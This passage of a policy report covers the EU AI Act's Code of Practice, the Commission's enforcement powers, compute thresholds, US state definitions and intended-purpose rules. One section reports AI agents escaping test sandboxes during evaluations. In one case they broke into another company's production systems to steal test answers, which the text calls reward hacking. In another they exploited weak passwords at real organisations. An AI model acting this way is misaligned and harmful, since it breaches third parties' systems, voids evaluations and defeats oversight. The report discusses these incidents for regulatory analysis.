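The Act sets no maximum failure rate for models. Companies can show that they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary document whose safety chapter sets out a procedure for meeting the Act's duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers that chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects leading developers to test and secure their models.

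Each company first writes a framework that sets out its risk tiers, the safeguards each tier requires and an estimate of when it expects a model to pass the highest tier it has reached so far. At least before a model goes on the market, it then works through four steps:

1. It identifies the systemic risks, starting from a list in the Code and adding any others that the model may pose. The Commission's own list covers cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation of people, loss of control over a model, damage to fundamental rights, and incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*.
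2. It analyses each risk by collecting outside information, testing the model, working out how harm could come about and estimating how likely and severe it would be.
3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable by the criteria in its framework.
4. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again from the first step.

Companies also run lighter tests at intermediate points, such as when training compute or the number of users passes a threshold. They review the framework every 12 months, or sooner if a serious incident or near miss suggests it no longer works. They send the AI Office a report on each model before release, as the law firm BCLP explains.

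According to the same firm, a company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. For other incidents it can have up to 15 days, with updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the problem being resolved, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025).

This procedure is a sensible response to the coverage problem. Nobody can prove that a general model will not fail, so the Code requires companies to commit in advance to what they would find unacceptable and then explain how they checked. Its weakness is that each company sets its own criteria, runs most of the tests and decides whether to go ahead. In an open letter, The Future Society and other groups object that the most demanding duties therefore rest on what providers declare about themselves, and they ask the EU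 to build the capacity to verify those declarations (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). A provider that does not sign still has the legal duties and must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them.

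### Models that got out of their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, including its flagship, had broken out of a secure test environment. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the models used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. They were looking for the answers to the test. *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (ECO, 2026) puts the number of agents involved at more than 700.

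On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had broken into real organisations during cybersecurity tests, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*. The test environments were supposed to be isolated, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* traces the mistake to Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner, and adds that the models got into three organisations by fairly simple methods, such as exploiting weak passwords.

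The two cases call for different remedies. Anthropic's testers mistakenly thought they had closed the environment, and better checks on the setup should catch most such mistakes. OpenAI's models got past a barrier that was in place. That is harder to prevent, because the environment has to withstand the model's strongest attack, and the purpose of a cybersecurity test is to find out how strong that attack is. Testers can start with few tools and permissions and add more as they learn, although these limits may lead them to underestimate the model's full ability.

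Testing an agent can itself do harm because the agent acts during the test, whereas testing a credit scorer cannot hurt anyone because it only produces a number. The harm in both incidents came from test runs rather than from millions of uses, so monitoring customers' use would not have prevented either one, and the 3/n rule would not have helped much.

The agent's broad abilities made the OpenAI case possible. An image classifier cannot go looking for the answer to a hard question, while a general agent can write code, search for flaws and use other people's systems. The testers had one task in mind, but the agent could use all its other abilities too. The break-in also made the test result invalid, because a score obtained with stolen answers is not evidence of the skill being tested. The case resembles the reward hacking described in the previous section, except that the cheating affected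 another company.

The companies may not know the full extent of this behaviour. Virkkunen told journalists in November that developers sometimes do not know what their agents are doing, and that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press.

### What the Commission can check

On 2 August 2026, days after these disclosures, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can start by demanding documents under Article 91 of the AI Act. If the documents are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so under Article 92.

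Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can ask for a model's weights, its source code, the machines that host it and any level of access that the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off logging of the evaluators' work, which would keep the company from learning the test questions. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is initial evidence of an infringement. Fines for general-purpose providers can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

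With this access, the Commission can establish whether a company ran the tests it described, whether others get the same results when they repeat those tests, and whether the company reported its incidents. The Commission's own tests of the model have the same limits as the company's, so they could uncover a danger but could not rule one out.

Staffing limits how much testing and supervision the Commission can do. Stan reported that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 people when the Commission's powers took effect, and Pisonero Hernández reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The Commission was adding 38 people, according to McNeil (2026) in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that it can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts. In a statement accompanying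 the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter called for 100 people in the safety unit alone. They also called for much higher pay for technical staff, as in the UK's AI Security Institute.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Borak (2026) reported the requests on the 26th in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received the requests. Virkkunen said that about ten, the developers of the most advanced models, got questions about safety, and about 20 got questions about copyright and training data.

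The safety questions covered security, the use of outside evaluators and monitoring after release. The Commission enclosed guidance on how an outside evaluation should work. It is also building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), and will need to contain the models it tests there at least as well as the companies do.

On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents. It asked how many there had been, which had affected Europe and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. Uuk notes that it also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The companies replied on 24 November. In early December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both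 companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. On that reading, a model that escapes from a test before release is outside the rules. But the duty to assess systemic risks extends to risks from a model's development, and the Code, which both companies signed, covers the period before release. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption would not apply to any model already on the market at the time of the test.

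## How laws decide which models count as general-purpose

The Commission's new powers apply to a company only if its model falls into a category that the AI Act defines. Classifying a credit-scoring system is fairly easy, because its use is written in the contract and manual. Breadth is harder to define in law. The EU describes it in words and uses a training-compute figure to make the description easier to apply. California and New York write a compute figure into the definition itself, and many other countries define models by the kind of content they produce.

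### The European definition, phrase by phrase

The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model mentions models trained on a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale", which for language models means hiding words and predicting them. The word "including" introduces this as an example, so a broad model trained another way would still fall under the definition.

The model must also display "significant generality" and be "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". This is the hardest part of the definition to apply, because the Act does not say how many tasks a model must perform or how well it must perform them. The wording does make clear that classification depends on a model's abilities, so a company cannot take a broad model out of the category by selling it as a homework helper.

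Under the next phrase, it doesn't matter how the model reaches the market. Companies can offer it through an API, as a download, in a software library or as a physical copy. The European Commission also counts a model that a company builds into its own product but never sells separately. It must then be possible to integrate the model into "a variety of downstream systems or applications", even if nobody has done so yet.

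The sentence ends with an exception for models still in research, development or prototyping. Lawyers disagree about how that exception applies to the July 2026 escapes.

### The test of 10^23 operations

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give companies an indicative test for checking whether a model meets this definition. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (including speech and computer code), images from text, or video from text. The Commission decided that listing the abilities a model must have was not feasible, because such models have too many uses.

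The figure comes from a recital of the Act, which treats models with at least a billion weights, trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data, as significantly general. Training compute combines the size of the model and the amount of data in one number. A common approximation for language models is:

training compute ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

A model with a billion weights reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens, and a model with ten billion weights after about 1.7 trillion. The Commission originally proposed a different threshold. It moved to 10^23 after deciding that the smaller models among its first examples were unrepresentative because academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research.

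The second part of the test excludes models that need a lot of computing for a narrow job. The Commission reasons that a model that can use language can communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other medium gives a model as wide a range of abilities. It accepts that image and video generators are usually narrower, but includes them because they can produce many kinds of picture.

The guidelines apply the test to ten invented models:

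| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Meets the test? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on a broad range of text | 10^24 | Yes | Probably |
| Language model that cannot do a wide range of tasks | 10^22 | No | No |
| Speech transcriber | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Speech generator | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Image upscaler | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Model that fills in damaged parts of images | 10^24 | Yes | No |
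| Music generator that can sing lyrics | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Sound-effects generator with poor speech | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Chess or video-game player | 10^24 | No | No |
| Weather model | 10^24 | No | No |

The broad language model and the transcriber used the same amount of compute and both produce text, so both meet the test. But the category excludes models that can competently do only a narrow set of tasks, so the transcriber, which can only turn speech into text, is not in it. A model that fails the test can still be included if, exceptionally, it can do a wide range of tasks.

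Six of the ten examples meet the test and still fall outside the category, so the number cannot settle a doubtful case. Someone still has to judge whether the model competently performs a wide range of tasks, a judgement the test was meant to spare companies. The examples don't show how often the test errs, because the Commission presumably chose them to illustrate exceptions. The upscaler is an odd example because it turns images into images, and the test covers only images made from text.

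The test works well for an ordinary chatbot model, since its developer can do the arithmetic in an afternoon and nobody would dispute the answer. AlphaFold 3 is a borderline case, but it fails the test because it generates neither language nor pictures. The Commission says it may use benchmarks in future.

The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But few providers will want to ignore the guidelines, because the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

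A provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to the firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence can be exempt from the first two duties, unless the model has systemic risk.

### The presumption of systemic risk at 10^25

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model is among the most advanced, and so has systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the figure used to identify general-purpose models. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

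Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Together they perform 4 × 10^18 per second and reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days. With 100,000 such chips, it would take about three days.

The word "cumulative" matters because training no longer ends with pretraining. The Commission treats everything that a provider does to a model after the start of the large pretraining run as part of the same model's life. If a company spent 9 × 10^24 FLOP on pretraining and later added 2 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning, the model would cross the line during the later stage. It might already be on sale by then. (Different rules apply when another firm does the modifying.)

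The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that the model will cross it. Because developers reserve their computing well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the large pretraining run starts, so the duty to notify can arise before the model exists. A notification gives the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explains how the provider calculated it. A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep tracking its total.

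Providers can contest the presumption by showing that their model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risks, usually by showing that it is not among the most advanced. Forecast or actual benchmark results are the main evidence, and the Commission strongly advises adding details such as the number of weights, the training methods and the tools the model will use. The provider bears the burden of proof and must keep meeting its duties while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the argument, those duties end from that point, but the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

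A provider cannot show that its model poses no systemic risks by pointing to safeguards, whether built or planned. The European Commission holds that a model with high-impact capabilities still poses these risks even when its provider has taken steps against them, and that the provider must keep assessing and reducing them. The safeguards count towards meeting the provider's duties.

This position follows from the difference between a model and a system, because a filter usually protects only the product it sits in. Further training may also weaken refusals that the developer trained into the model. If promising a filter removed a model from the category, the provider would have no continuing duty to test whether the filter worked. The drawback of this position is that a company with excellent safeguards has the same legal duties as one with poor safeguards, and its only advantage is that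 they are easier to fulfil.

### Whether the figures have changed

Neither figure had changed by the autumn of 2026, as far as public sources show, although pressure to raise the higher one began more than a year earlier. Article 51 of the Act, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, without reopening the law.

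France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, and a way to rebut the presumption. In February 2026, LexisNexis reported in *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* that an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities.

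By April the Commission had still not committed to updating the 10^25 threshold, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass it within months. The amendment to the Act that took effect in July postponed duties for high-risk systems but did not suspend or defer those for general-purpose models, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains. In September Bertin Martens of Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, criticised the 10^25 threshold, which was still in place. UDN's *歐盟AI法規面臨競爭與企業出走壓力 智庫籲重審標準* reports that he expects hundreds of models to pass it in the next few years and does not know how the AI Office will supervise them all.

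Whether a higher threshold would be better depends on which models the law is meant to cover. As developers' budgets grow, more models pass any fixed threshold, including many that are no longer among the most advanced. But training methods also improve, so the same ability takes less compute. If the compute needed fell by two-thirds each year, an ability that once took 10^25 FLOP would take about 3.7 × 10^23 after three years, far below the threshold.

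If a model is dangerous because it is more capable than anything society has prepared for, the first effect matters more and the threshold should rise. If the danger comes from a particular ability, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon, a model does not become safer when newer models overtake it, so the second effect matters more and raising the threshold would make things worse. The Act compares each model with the most advanced ones, and the Commission says that it does not have a fixed level of capability in mind. A developer could therefore argue that its model no longer belongs in the category because competitors had moved ahead, even though its abilities had not changed.

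### California and New York

The United States was the first country to put compute thresholds into law. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) identifies President Biden's executive order of October 2023 as the first example in practice. President Trump revoked the order on taking office. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill with a compute threshold, but the governor vetoed it.

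California's SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, became law in 2025. It defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The law applies its heaviest duties only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

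Wang and colleagues criticise a version of the bill for New York's RAISE Act that defined AI as something that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. That definition describes a credit scorer, but the bill's provisions on the theft of model weights were clearly aimed at generative models. They found the opposite mistake in a New Mexico bill, which applied to systems that generate content but required disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind each output, which a lender can list for a credit score but nobody can list for a chatbot's reply. In 2026 New York amended its law to follow California's definitions closely, including the 10^26 threshold and the phrase about generality of output.

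| Category | Description in words | Compute figure | Effect of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU general-purpose model | Displays significant generality | 10^23 | Indicates membership, with exceptions both ways |
| EU model with systemic risk | Matches the most advanced models | 10^25 | Creates a presumption that the provider can contest |
| Frontier model in California and New York | Designed for generality of output | 10^26 | Forms part of the definition |

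California's phrase "designed for" concerns what the developer set out to build, which investigators can look for in plans and training data, while the EU's "displays" concerns what the finished model can do. A developer that aimed at a narrow product and ended up with a broad one would therefore have a general-purpose model in the EU but, on a literal reading, no foundation model in California. Such cases should be rare at 10^26 operations, since hardly anyone uses that much computation without wanting a broad model.

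The two systems will differ more often because of their compute thresholds. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations and sold in both markets falls under the EU's systemic-risk duties but not under either state's frontier rules. The states give companies more certainty because no one can designate a model below the threshold as a frontier model. For the same reason, the states can't apply their frontier rules to a model below the threshold that turns out to be dangerous.

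### Definitions in twenty other places

Most countries have no developer working at the frontier and write rules for models that come from abroad. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines 101 laws, guidelines and strategies from 19 countries and the EU, as of 30 July 2026. It calls them middle powers because none is home to a developer that has trained a model above California's 10^26 line. France and Canada are borderline cases because Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models, but with estimated compute below that line. Mistral also matters to the European argument, because raising the EU's line to 10^26 would take its existing models out of the presumption.

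Seventeen of the 20 jurisdictions have at least one definition of general-purpose AI or something close to it. Peru, South Africa and Switzerland have none. In 15 of the 17, coverage depends on whether a model matches a written description, on the type of content it produces, or on both. Only the EU and South Korea also use a capability trigger and give an authority the power to designate models. South Korea adds a test based on how people use the model.

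Schwab and colleagues checked 52 definitions of generative AI against six features, one of which was the ability to perform a variety of tasks. More than two-thirds of the definitions leave that feature out. Eighteen contain none of the six, because they define generative AI purely by its output. The Commission's speech generator is clearly generative but not general, so a definition based on output would cover it, while the EU's does not.

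Half of the definitions describe a model, and only four describe a system in the EU's sense. Many of the others mix the two or refer only to "AI" or "technology". These definitions may leave a developer unsure whether a rule covers training a model or running a product built on it, and so whether the duty falls on the developer or on a customer.

Of the 20 binding instruments, 15 impose duties without defining general-purpose AI, whereas nearly half of the non-binding ones define it. The lack of a definition may matter less in practice than it seems, because a rule against deepfakes in elections can work without defining the models that make them, and many of these instruments regulate deployers, platforms or courts. But outside the EU, Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty on developers to evaluate their models.

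The EU's Act comes out best on all six features partly because the researchers drew on it when choosing those features. To check whether the results depended on instruments that define only generative AI, they removed those 12 instruments, and the main patterns became sharper.

### Regulating the model or its uses

All of these definitions assume that it makes sense to regulate the model itself. Wang and colleagues doubt this because a general model's uses don't share a danger that one rule could address. These uses share only technical features, such as the model's size or training compute. Regulators who want one rule for the whole model therefore use these features, which are easy to measure but are weak predictors of whether a particular use will hurt anyone.

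They make four objections to compute thresholds. A threshold can cover harmless work, such as climate modelling, and miss harmful work that needs little compute, such as a bot that spreads misinformation. It goes out of date as developers find ways to get the same abilities with less compute. It also gives companies a reason to choose designs that fall outside the rule.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the last problem with an example from farming. EU law on genetically modified crops was aimed at recombinant DNA technology. Some seed producers switched to chemicals or radiation that cause random mutations, producing crops with similar commercial traits that fell outside the definition. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that these crops may carry comparable or even greater risks. The legal scholar Dan Burk calls such workarounds "perverse innovation".

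The EU's rules already answer some of these objections. The weather model in the Commission's examples does not count as general-purpose, however much compute it uses, because it generates no language. The Commission can also designate models below the compute threshold, which at least on paper deals with the dangerous ones. The objection that developers can reach the same capability with less compute is harder to meet, since a small model trained on a stronger one's answers can outscore a much larger model, as it did in the ability tests of Burden and colleagues.

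Wang and colleagues do not reject technical measures completely. They would allow them when three conditions hold:

1. Rules that ignore the technology and target conduct or harm are demonstrably impractical.
2. The risk is severe and plausible, and it comes from the existence or configuration of the technology itself.
3. The benefits of the technical rule outweigh the harm it does.

They illustrate the first condition with nuclear power, where the damage from an accident is so lasting that the law controls materials and plants in advance. Their example for the second is fake sexual images of real people. Image generators produce these cheaply and in bulk, and a required filter could prevent them. Their example for the third is facial recognition, which some cities and states have banned because they judged that its dangers outweighed its security benefits.

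The European compute threshold of 10^25 meets these conditions better than the one of 10^23. The case for it is reasonable because its main targets include help with weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over a model, where punishing somebody afterwards would be of little use. It is still open to dispute whether compute identifies the right models. The 10^23 threshold triggers duties such as documentation and a copyright policy, which address risks that few people would call catastrophic. It is justified instead because a firm building a hiring tool on another company's model cannot meet its own duties without information that only the model's developer has.

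Supporters of compute thresholds reply that the available alternatives are worse when regulators have to act. Wang and colleagues concede much of this case. Compute is a consistent measure across companies, and a regulator can check it without first working out what people will do with the model. The Commission's guidelines describe two ways of estimating it. One multiplies the number of chips by their speed and the time they ran. The other uses the model's design and the amount of training data, as in the formula above. If a company's two estimates differ widely, the regulator has reason to ask why.

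Timing may be the better argument for a compute threshold. Developers cannot measure a model's benchmark scores until it exists, and evidence of harm arrives later still. Compute is the one relevant quantity a developer knows before training, so regulators can use it to prepare tests and staff in advance. A threshold also exempts small developers without requiring them to prove that their models are harmless.

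Neither advantage makes compute a good measure of danger. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends compute only as a first filter. It argues that crossing a threshold should lead to notification and closer examination, and that the results should determine what safeguards the developer needs. The EU's approach is close to this, since providers above its threshold mainly have to test the model, assess its risks and decide how to address them. It would fit better if the Commission could process notifications quickly, which is doubtful if Martens is right about hundreds of models.

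Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) argues that evidence increasingly contradicts the assumption that more compute means more risk. Cohere develops models and has an interest in lighter rules, but that does not make its argument wrong, and people who favour compute as a first filter accept that it is an imperfect proxy. They disagree mostly about how much regulation should depend on a compute threshold. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* questioned 166 experts in 2024, who generally agreed that different thresholds should serve different purposes but disagreed about the role of training compute.

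A regulator could instead decide what to regulate separately for each harm. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) argue that a rule works better the more precisely lawmakers identify the harm and the party best placed to prevent it, and that rules become blunter the further they are from the final use. For biased hiring decisions, this suggests regulating the firms that make and use hiring software. For biological weapons, Wang and colleagues note that an attacker still needs materials and laboratories, which governments can screen and license, so part of the answer may not involve AI models.

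A model's developer is best placed to act on some harms, such as sexual imagery of children, an example Schwab and colleagues give. Whether a model can produce these images depends on its training data and safety training, but the images can appear wherever anyone uses the model. A rule on uses can punish the person who makes such an image, but only after it exists. In the jurisdictions Schwab and colleagues studied, bans on what people do with a system outnumber bans on what a system can do by nearly four to one, so enforcement generally has to wait for harm.

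Many of those governments may have little choice. The researcher Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues examine, thinks that countries without a frontier developer cannot realistically constrain the companies that train the models, and should concentrate on how people deploy them. The EU has a large enough market to attempt both, and it has rules for high-risk products as well as for models.

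## Rules that depend on what a product is for

The EU's rules for high-risk products depend on what the provider intends a product to do. Much product safety law works this way. A kitchen knife and a scalpel are both sharp blades, but only the maker of the scalpel has to show that it is fit for surgery. Once a maker declares a purpose, the regulator knows which tests to ask for and the buyer knows which uses those tests covered. A general AI assistant fits this approach badly, because its provider can sell it for almost any kind of work without naming one.

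### How a purpose leads to duties

An AI system can become high-risk under the AI Act in two ways. One is through existing product law, if the system is a regulated product that an independent body has to check before sale, or a safety component of such a product. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) notes that the Commission's draft guidelines define "safety component" broadly. Lane assistance in a car can count even if the maker sells it as a convenience, because a malfunction could hurt someone.

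The other way is through a list of uses in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, credit, policing and border control. Only the specific uses named in each area count, and the Commission can change the list without new legislation. The provider has to classify the system before putting it on the market, so the duties can apply before anyone has used it.

According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), a provider of a high-risk system must run risk and quality management systems, control the quality of its training data, keep detailed technical documentation, give deployers instructions, monitor the product after sale and register it in a public EU database. Data Protection Report explains that the provider must also assess the product against the Act's requirements and declare that it conforms, or in some cases have an outside body assess it. The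 product's intended purpose is also the standard for judging whether the provider has met these duties.

The Act exempts some systems on the list because they have little influence on the decision. The European Commission sets out four grounds in its draft: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, looks for patterns in past decisions, or prepares material for a later assessment. A system that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate or predict things about them, can never be exempt. Providers judge for themselves whether their systems qualify, but they must document their reasons and register the system. If an authority finds that a provider misclassified a system to avoid the rules, it can fine the provider.

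### Products sold for everything

The European Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026 address general systems in a single paragraph. The Commission proposes that if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose will include those uses and the system will be high-risk. This applies particularly where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do.

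A provider cannot avoid this just by excluding a use in its terms of service if its examples or advertising promote that use. Any limit has to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials, including contracts, usage policies, sales material and technical documents.

The draft also holds that reasonably foreseeable misuse falls outside a system's intended purpose. This can be reconciled with the paragraph on general systems, where foreseeability counts against the provider, if the provider's materials determine whether a foreseeable use is misuse. For example, if employers will foreseeably use an assistant to screen applicants, screening is part of its intended purpose when the provider has said nothing about hiring, but is misuse when the provider has clearly excluded hiring throughout its materials.

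Smith (2026), in *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default*, notes that this changes what some people had assumed about general-purpose assistants, presumably that a product with no particular purpose had no high-risk purpose either. DLA Piper (2026) reads the paragraph as a presumption against broadly marketed systems and thinks it may set a high bar, since many providers advertise their products for human resources, legal research and public-sector decisions.

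Taken literally, the default would be almost impossible to comply with. A provider that excluded nothing would have to show that its assistant was fit for marking exams, scoring borrowers, assessing asylum applications and everything else on the list, each with its own data and measure of error. Few companies would attempt that, so providers are more likely to exclude most of the list and seek compliance for the one or two uses that bring in enough money.

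A system's abilities alone don't make it high-risk. In a footnote on software for comparing tenders, the Commission explains that a system is not high-risk merely because it could in theory evaluate a self-employed bidder. The Act takes the opposite approach to general-purpose models, where a provider cannot take a broad model out of the category by how it describes the model.

### One assistant, sold to recruiters in three ways

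Suppose a company sells an assistant built on a general model. The three cases below differ only in how the company markets it.

| How the company markets it to recruiters | Classification under the draft | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| As an assistant for any office task, with shortlisting among the examples in its adverts and a clause in the terms of service excluding hiring decisions | High-risk | The adverts promote the use that the clause excludes |
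| As a tool that ranks applicants by their CVs | High-risk | Evaluating candidates is on the Annex III list |
| As a tool that books interviews and acknowledges applications, with screening excluded in all its materials | Exempt | It performs a narrow procedural task |

In the first case, removing the clause would not help, because an assistant sold for any task with no exclusions is high-risk by default. To change the result, the company would have to stop advertising it for shortlisting and consistently exclude hiring uses.

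In the second case, it makes no difference that a recruiter has the final say. The Commission gives the example of a tool that scores and ranks candidates but lets recruiters overrule it. The tool is still high-risk because its rankings are a main input to the decision and could, for instance, push disabled candidates down the list. Human oversight is one of the duties that come with high-risk status, so a provider cannot use it to escape that status.

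The third product, the scheduling assistant, can lose its exemption even though its job is simple. The Commission treats connected systems, expressly including AI agents, as one system when they jointly influence a decision. If the assistant passes its results to another agent that decides whom to interview first, it is no longer exempt. The company also has to document its reasons for claiming the exemption and register the product. If an employer ignores the exclusion and asks the assistant to rank CVs, that employer may become the provider of a high-risk system.

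Small differences in function matter as much as marketing. Software that writes a job description from a recruiter's list of skills is exempt. If the software chooses the required skills itself, the Commission considers it high-risk, because those requirements affect who gets the job. Software that sorts information from CVs into a searchable database is exempt, but software that searches the database for the best matches is not.

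The assistant is not on the list if it is sold to applicants. Tools that help candidates tailor their CVs, or that rank vacancies for them, fall outside the category because the candidate controls them rather than the employer. So the Commission would classify the same comparison of a CV with a job advert differently depending on who asked for it. This is sensible, because only the employer's use can shut a person out of a job.

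### The final text and the new dates

As far as public sources show, the Commission had not published final guidelines by late November 2026, so it is unknown whether the paragraph on general systems will stay in the final version. The consultation was due to end on 23 June but ran until 23 July, according to Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?*. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described the guidelines as a draft on 12 November. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide, reports that the Commission plans to adopt them by the end of the year. Even the final version will not bind companies or courts, but national authorities will probably use it as a starting point.

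Companies have more time than they expected. The July 2026 amendment to the Act moved the start of the high-risk duties:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products and their safety components | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows the EU's official standards is presumed to comply with the Act, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025, since updated). The rest are still in development. The new dates do not depend on them, so Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies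 not to plan on a further extension.

Systems already on the market when the duties start are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 and then left unchanged could therefore stay exempt. Products built on general models are less likely to stay exempt for long, because their developers often replace the underlying model. Replacing the model may well count as a significant change even if the interface stays the same, although the Commission has not yet settled the question.

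### Medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also regulates products according to their purpose. Federal law defines a medical device partly as a product intended for use in diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Under FDA regulations, intended use means the "objective intent" of whoever is responsible for the product's labelling. Labels and advertising are the usual evidence, but the agency can also consider the product's design and the circumstances in which it is sold.

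On this test, a general chatbot does not become a device just because it can answer a question about a rash, but the same model does if a company sells it as a skin-cancer checker. Cases in between are harder, such as a company that adds a health section to its chatbot, invites users to upload blood results and advertises stories of people who found a diagnosis that way. Each step adds evidence of a medical purpose and makes a disclaimer that the chatbot gives no medical advice less convincing. The FDA can weigh all this evidence together, much as the Commission's draft would have European authorities do.

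In 2016, Congress excluded some software for health professionals from the definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must support a professional's decision without analysing medical images, and the professional must be able to review the basis for its recommendations independently. A program that applies a published dosing rule can easily meet the review requirement. A language model can write out reasons for a recommendation, but they may not be the reasons that produced it. Software that advises patients directly does not qualify.

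The intended-use test can therefore place the heavier burden on the more careful company. A start-up that builds an app to assess skin rashes, tests it on thousands of photographs and sells it for that purpose must satisfy the FDA's device rules. A general chatbot may answer the same question for far more people without having to meet those rules. There is good reason to check the start-up's claim, because people will rely on it, but patients may rely on the chatbot's answer just as much.

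Utah has instead defined the permitted use itself. In October 2026 a state-approved pilot began in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

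The stages make statistical sense. If the physicians find no serious errors among the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as 3% by the 3/n rule, so it would be rash to stop checking. After 500 clean cases, that upper bound falls to 0.6%. Rarer errors could still occur, but the short list of treatments limits how much harm they can do. The pilot would work the same way with a general model or a specialised one, because the limits apply to what the system may prescribe. The drawback is that a regulator has to design such limits separately for every use.

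### Banking

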